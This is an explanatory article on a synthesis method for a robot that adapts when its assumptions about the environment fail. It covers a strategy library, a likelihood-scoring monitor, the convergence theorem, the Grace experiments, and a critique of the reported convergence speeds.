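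Before deployment, their method computes a strategy for every subset of the assumptions. For a flat with one assumption about the kitchen door and one about the bedroom door, it computes four: one for both assumptions, one for each alone and one for neither. Each strategy satisfies as many guarantees as possible when only the assumptions in its subset hold. Each must also be non-conflicting, so that the robot never blocks a door, and must stay within the states from which a non-conflicting agent can win the original game.

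The method fills this library by solving one game for each pair of guarantee set and assumption set. It starts with the largest sets of guarantees and the smallest sets of assumptions, and for each state and each subset of assumptions it keeps the first strategy that works. This takes time singly exponential in the number of assumptions and guarantees. Computing a single fixed strategy that works equally well for every combination would take doubly exponential time with the existing method.

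#### A monitor that gives a likelihood

The robot has to find out at run time which doors keep opening. Krishna and colleagues use a monitor that outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each door instead of a verdict. The score starts at 1, and the monitor multiplies it by 1 − α at each step with the door shut. When the door opens, the monitor resets the score to 1 and multiplies α by a constant λ below 1, so the score falls more slowly from then on.

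The experiments used a starting value of 0.5 for α and 0.9 for λ. With these values, a door that opens every tenth step has the following lowest scores between openings.

| Openings so far | α | Lowest score before the next opening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| 40 | 0.007 | 0.94 |

If the door keeps opening at bounded intervals, even the lowest scores approach 1. If it stops opening, α stays constant and the score falls to 0. The monitor doesn't need the length of the intervals as an input. This is consistent with the rule that no monitor can confirm or refute a liveness property, because the score at any finite step is not a final verdict.

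The monitor reacts slowly when a door that has worked reliably fails. After 100 openings, α is about 0.000013, and if the door then jams, its score takes roughly 52,000 steps to fall by half. The robot would give up on a new door within a few steps but wait a very long time for one that had always worked.

At each step *t*, the robot picks a strategy at random, with probabilities proportional to a set of weights. To compute the weight for a non-empty set of assumptions B from the scores, Krishna and colleagues take the lowest score inside B and subtract either the highest score outside it or a correction γ = 1/ln(3 + *t*), whichever is larger. If the result is *s*, the weight is (1 + *s*)/(1 − *s*), which is large when every assumption in B seems to hold and no other does. A separate monitor supplies the weight for the case that no assumption holds.

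#### The theorem and its conditions

Krishna and colleagues prove that the probability of choosing the right strategy, the one for exactly those assumptions that the environment satisfies, approaches 1 over time. If the environment satisfies all the assumptions, the robot also satisfies the original specification. The proof is difficult because the robot's choices affect what the monitors observe, and the monitors' output affects the robot's choices. The proof handles this mutual dependence by showing that, whatever has happened so far, each strategy still has some chance of running for many steps in a row, which gives the monitors time to observe how the environment behaves.

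The theorem needs two conditions on the environment.

1. The set of assumptions that the environment keeps doesn't depend on the agent's strategy, as long as that strategy is non-conflicting.
2. Against any fixed strategy of the agent, each of these assumptions comes true again within some bounded number of steps.

These conditions replace the assumption that every door opens infinitely often. They are weaker because they let doors stay shut, but they also rule out some behaviour that the old assumption allowed. A door that opens at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on meets the old assumption, but the growing intervals break the second condition. With the values above, the door's score drops close to 0 before each opening. A caretaker who opens a door only when the robot is waiting in front of it breaks the first condition, because the robot's behaviour decides which assumptions hold.

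The theorem also allows for early mistakes that can't be undone. If the robot tries the wrong strategy and rolls down a step it can't climb, the theorem guarantees only the best result it can still achieve from there.

A much simpler method would keep the same long-run guarantee under these conditions. Krishna and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which an agent and its environment each show one side of a coin, and the agent wants infinitely many matches. The agent shows heads for one step, tails for two, heads for three, and so on. If the environment shows tails at least once in every interval of some bounded length, the tails phases eventually become long enough that each one contains a match. The agent never needs a monitor, but its heads phases also keep getting longer, so the matches come in bursts that grow further apart. The same method applied to the vacuum robot would leave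 the kitchen uncleaned for longer each time, so the user would be dissatisfied even though the liveness guarantee holds.

#### The experiments

Krishna and colleagues built a prototype, Grace, and compared it with a version of the older robust synthesis method that they had made non-conflicting. The twelve test games had 12 to 54 states and two or three assumptions and guarantees each. Grace was faster on eight of them. It was slower on some small games, such as the coin game, where it took 6.6 seconds against 1.4 for the older method. On the largest scheduler, which had three assumptions and three guarantees, Grace took 2,787 seconds and the older method reached its one-hour limit. Singly exponential growth is therefore still steep, even with this few assumptions and guarantees.

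They also measured how many steps the robot's method takes to settle on the right strategy with a probability above 0.99. The averages ranged from 72 to 274, which doesn't fit the published formulas. At step 274, γ is about 0.18, which limits any weight to about 10. If the environment breaks at least one assumption, the set of all assumptions still has a weight of at least 0.7, so the probability of the right strategy can't exceed 0.94. If the environment keeps every assumption, a competing set has a weight of about 1 or more, so the limit is 0.91. By these formulas, the probability would pass 0.99 only after more than 10²⁰ steps.

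The prototype presumably used a smaller correction than the paper gives. The proof relies on γ shrinking very slowly, so the measured speeds may come from a variant the theorem doesn't cover. A robot following the published formulas could still choose well about nine times in ten after a few hundred steps, which may be enough for cleaning a flat.

The method handles only liveness assumptions. The game includes only the environment's legal moves, so if a door falls off its hinges and blocks the hall, the library has no strategy for that situation and the specification needs repair. The method also gives every guarantee equal weight. If the robot can keep visiting either two storerooms or the one room with its charger, it will choose the storerooms unless the model includes its battery.
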